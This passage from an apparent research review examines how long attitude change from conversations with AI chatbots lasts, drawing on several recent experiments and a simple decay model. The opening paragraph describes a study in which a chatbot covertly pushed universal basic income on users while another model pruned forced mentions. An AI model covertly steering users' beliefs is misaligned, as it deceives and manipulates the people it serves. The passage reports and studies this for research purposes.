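A bolder instruction might have persuaded people more. Velez and colleagues had another model check each mention of UBI and delete closing paragraphs in which it seemed forced, but people still noticed. The covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher than the control group did on whether it was trying to persuade them, and they were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it. People in the overt chat saw the chatbot's intention far more clearly, and their attitudes still moved by 0.36 SD. Over weeks, though, a user who notices can stop using the product, which ends the exposure.

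### Four weekly conversations on one topic

*Talk2AI* followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations of ten turns each. Each participant talked to the same model every week about the same topic, which was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each session, participants rated how strong they still found their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views, both on scales of up to 100.

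Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analysed these ratings and found that people who began highly convinced of their own arguments mostly stayed that way, a pattern they call longitudinal inertia. A typical rating moved about 10 points up or down from one session to the next. Participants reported that their opinions had changed, especially those who already trusted language models, but Carrillo and colleagues interpret this as a sense of having been influenced rather than as lasting change.

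So there is no sign that persuasion accumulated over 40 turns, but the study was not well suited to detecting it. Participants first rated their conviction after the first session, so the baseline already included any persuasion from the first ten turns. Little change after that could mean that participants were never persuaded, or that most of the change happened in the first week.

Part of the evidence for inertia comes from sorting the ratings into five bands and checking how often people stayed in the same one. The bands are so wide that a person whose conviction fell from 88 to 62 over the month would have stayed in the second-highest band. Answers to the question about changed views are also hard to add up across weeks, since someone who answers 40 every week might have moved a little further each time or might be reporting the same change four times.

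The models in *Talk2AI* had no side to argue for, either. The researchers told them to point out fallacies in the person's reasoning, keep replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject. The interface encouraged participants to challenge what the AI wrote. There was no control group. Of the 2,644 people who registered, the 770 in the study were those left after the researchers removed people with missing sessions or careless answers. People who found the conversations annoying had probably dropped out by week four.

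*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) also reports a study with repeated sessions over four weeks, in which people practised telling true information from false. They did much better while the AI was helping them, but their accuracy on new items straight after the help fell from week to week. Judging accuracy is a skill rather than an attitude, so the comparison with persuasion is loose, but here the benefit of one session did not carry over into the next.

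### What remains after weeks or months

Researchers measure persistence by contacting the same people again and repeating the question. The share that remains is

share retained = effect at follow-up / immediate effect

with both effects measured against a control group. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues did this a month after conversations with GPT-4o, using only people who answered both times. In one set of chats 36 percent of the effect remained, and in another 42 percent.

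Velez and colleagues tracked attitudes for longer in a side experiment on social media, which they ran before the UBI study. They paid people to discuss the subject with one of two chatbots, assigned at random. One argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. The persuasive chatbot moved attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, or 60 percent of the original. It was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD from the fifth week to the eighth, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, no longer distinguishable from zero. With standard errors of about 0.04 SD, the later fluctuations mean little, but the overall decline is clear.

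The longest follow-up is from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which compared AI with expert human persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3), so 14 percent remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable.

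| Study | Conversation | Delay | Share of effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Paid discussion, no fixed length | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 2 to 10 turns | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2 to 10 turns, median 14 minutes | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The first two rows imply that roughly 15 to 20 percent of the remaining effect disappears each week. That rate cannot have continued for ten months, because almost nothing would have been left. Either forgetting slows down, so a small part of the change becomes fairly stable, or the conversations in the 2026 experiments had unusually long-lasting effects.

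Results from smaller studies vary more. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, followed people for 18 weeks after they discussed legal kidney markets and free trade with GPT-3.5. Four kinds of argument changed attitudes at first, but by the seventh week only stories still had an effect. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference, which is similar to what Cacioppo and Petty found about recall.

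In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), each participant talked with a model that favoured either following moral rules or producing the best consequences. Two weeks later, the shift towards rules had partly worn off, while the shift towards consequences showed no significant decline. Each group had only about 60 people, so this difference may be due to chance.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no fading after 14 days among 400 people. The effect was 0.187 points at both measurements, although the confidence interval allows for a loss of nearly half. The conversation encouraged people to reflect on the limits of their own knowledge, and a change in how people describe themselves may fade at a different rate from a change in their views on a policy.

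### When the control group moves

An effect can shrink without people going back to their old beliefs. For *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed myths about psychology, such as that we use only 10 percent of our brains. Some had a three-round conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the myth they believed most strongly. Others read a textbook-style passage of similar length, and a control group talked with the AI about a neutral topic. The researchers asked participants about their beliefs again after ten days and after two months.

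| Average belief, 0 to 100 | Before | Just after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Neutral AI conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The gap in belief between the AI conversation group and the control group shrank from 33 points just after the session to 18 points at two months. Only 5 points of that 15-point drop came from people returning to the myth. The other 10 came from the control group, whose belief fell although nobody had tried to correct it. Regression to the mean probably explains much of that fall, because the researchers had chosen each person's highest-rated myth.

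Corbett and Tangen also compared how long the effects of conversation and text lasted. They report that the two had converged by two months, because the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. But the estimated advantage of conversation had hardly changed. Adjusted for starting belief, it was 9.8 points just after the session, 12.2 after ten days and 8.1 after two months (interval −1.1 to 17.3). Compared with the control group, conversation retained about 55 percent of its effect and text about 44 percent. The data are compatible with the advantage either fading or persisting.

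### Sessions that add up while their effects fade

If each session adds to an attitude while earlier gains fade, the total can level off even though every session works. Suppose that weekly sessions each add s points and that a share r of the accumulated change survives each week. Just after session n, the effect is

E(n) = s × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If s = 5 percentage points and r = 0.8, close to the weekly rates in the one-month and three-week follow-ups, the effect is 5 points after one session, 14.8 after four and 20.8 after eight, and it can never exceed 25. If only half the change survives each week, the effect is 9.4 points after four sessions and can never exceed 10. The plateau comes from forgetting, not from a listener who cannot move further or a persuader who has run out of arguments, so more frequent sessions would raise it. The formula is optimistic in assuming that the eighth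 session persuades as well as the first.

Forgetting also helps to explain the result of the UBI experiment. If 80 percent of an argument's effect survives each week, arguments that arrived at random times over eight weeks would retain, on average, a little under half of their effect by the end. That would reduce the 0.25 SD expected from the number of words to about 0.12 SD, which is inside the confidence interval for the complier effect. The true loss was probably smaller, because many people first encountered the argument in the last three weeks. Even so, the small number of words and some forgetting could together account for most of the gap between covert and overt persuasion, even if people have no special resistance to repeated messages.

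Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted. If it faded as the GPT-4o effects did, about 0.13 to 0.15 SD would have remained after a month, roughly four times the covert effect at the end of eight weeks of persuasion.

### Whether longer conversations last better

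A longer conversation could leave a larger effect a month later simply because its initial effect was larger. The effect would be more durable only if a larger share of it remained. This is plausible because people who have had more time to think an argument through might hold on to its conclusion. In one older experiment, hearing a recorded message five times instead of once helped the attitude change last for four weeks, particularly when the source was credible.

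No published study appears to have tested whether longer conversations with AI have more lasting effects by assigning people to shorter and longer conversations and then contacting them again. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 paper reports persistence only for GPT-4o conversations of all lengths combined. Comparing studies does not help, because they differ in follow-up delay, topic and model.

The 2026 comparison with human persuaders is the nearest substitute, because it randomly assigned people to the denser conversations. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, while elite debaters made between three and five. The AI retained 14 percent of its effect and the human persuaders 5 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought the AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages might leave people less opportunity to evaluate them critically. But the interval for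 the humans runs from below zero to 26 percent of their original effect, so the two shares could easily be the same. The AI's conversations also differed from the humans' in more than the number of claims.

Researchers could settle the question by adding a follow-up to a random-stopping experiment. On the plateau curve used earlier, eight turns produce 3.5 percentage points more attitude change than two, and detecting that difference straight after the chat requires about 415 people in each group. If both groups retained 40 percent of their attitude change after a month, the difference would be 1.4 points, and detecting it would require about 2,600 people in each group to complete the follow-up. Showing that the longer chats had retained a modestly larger share would require even more people.
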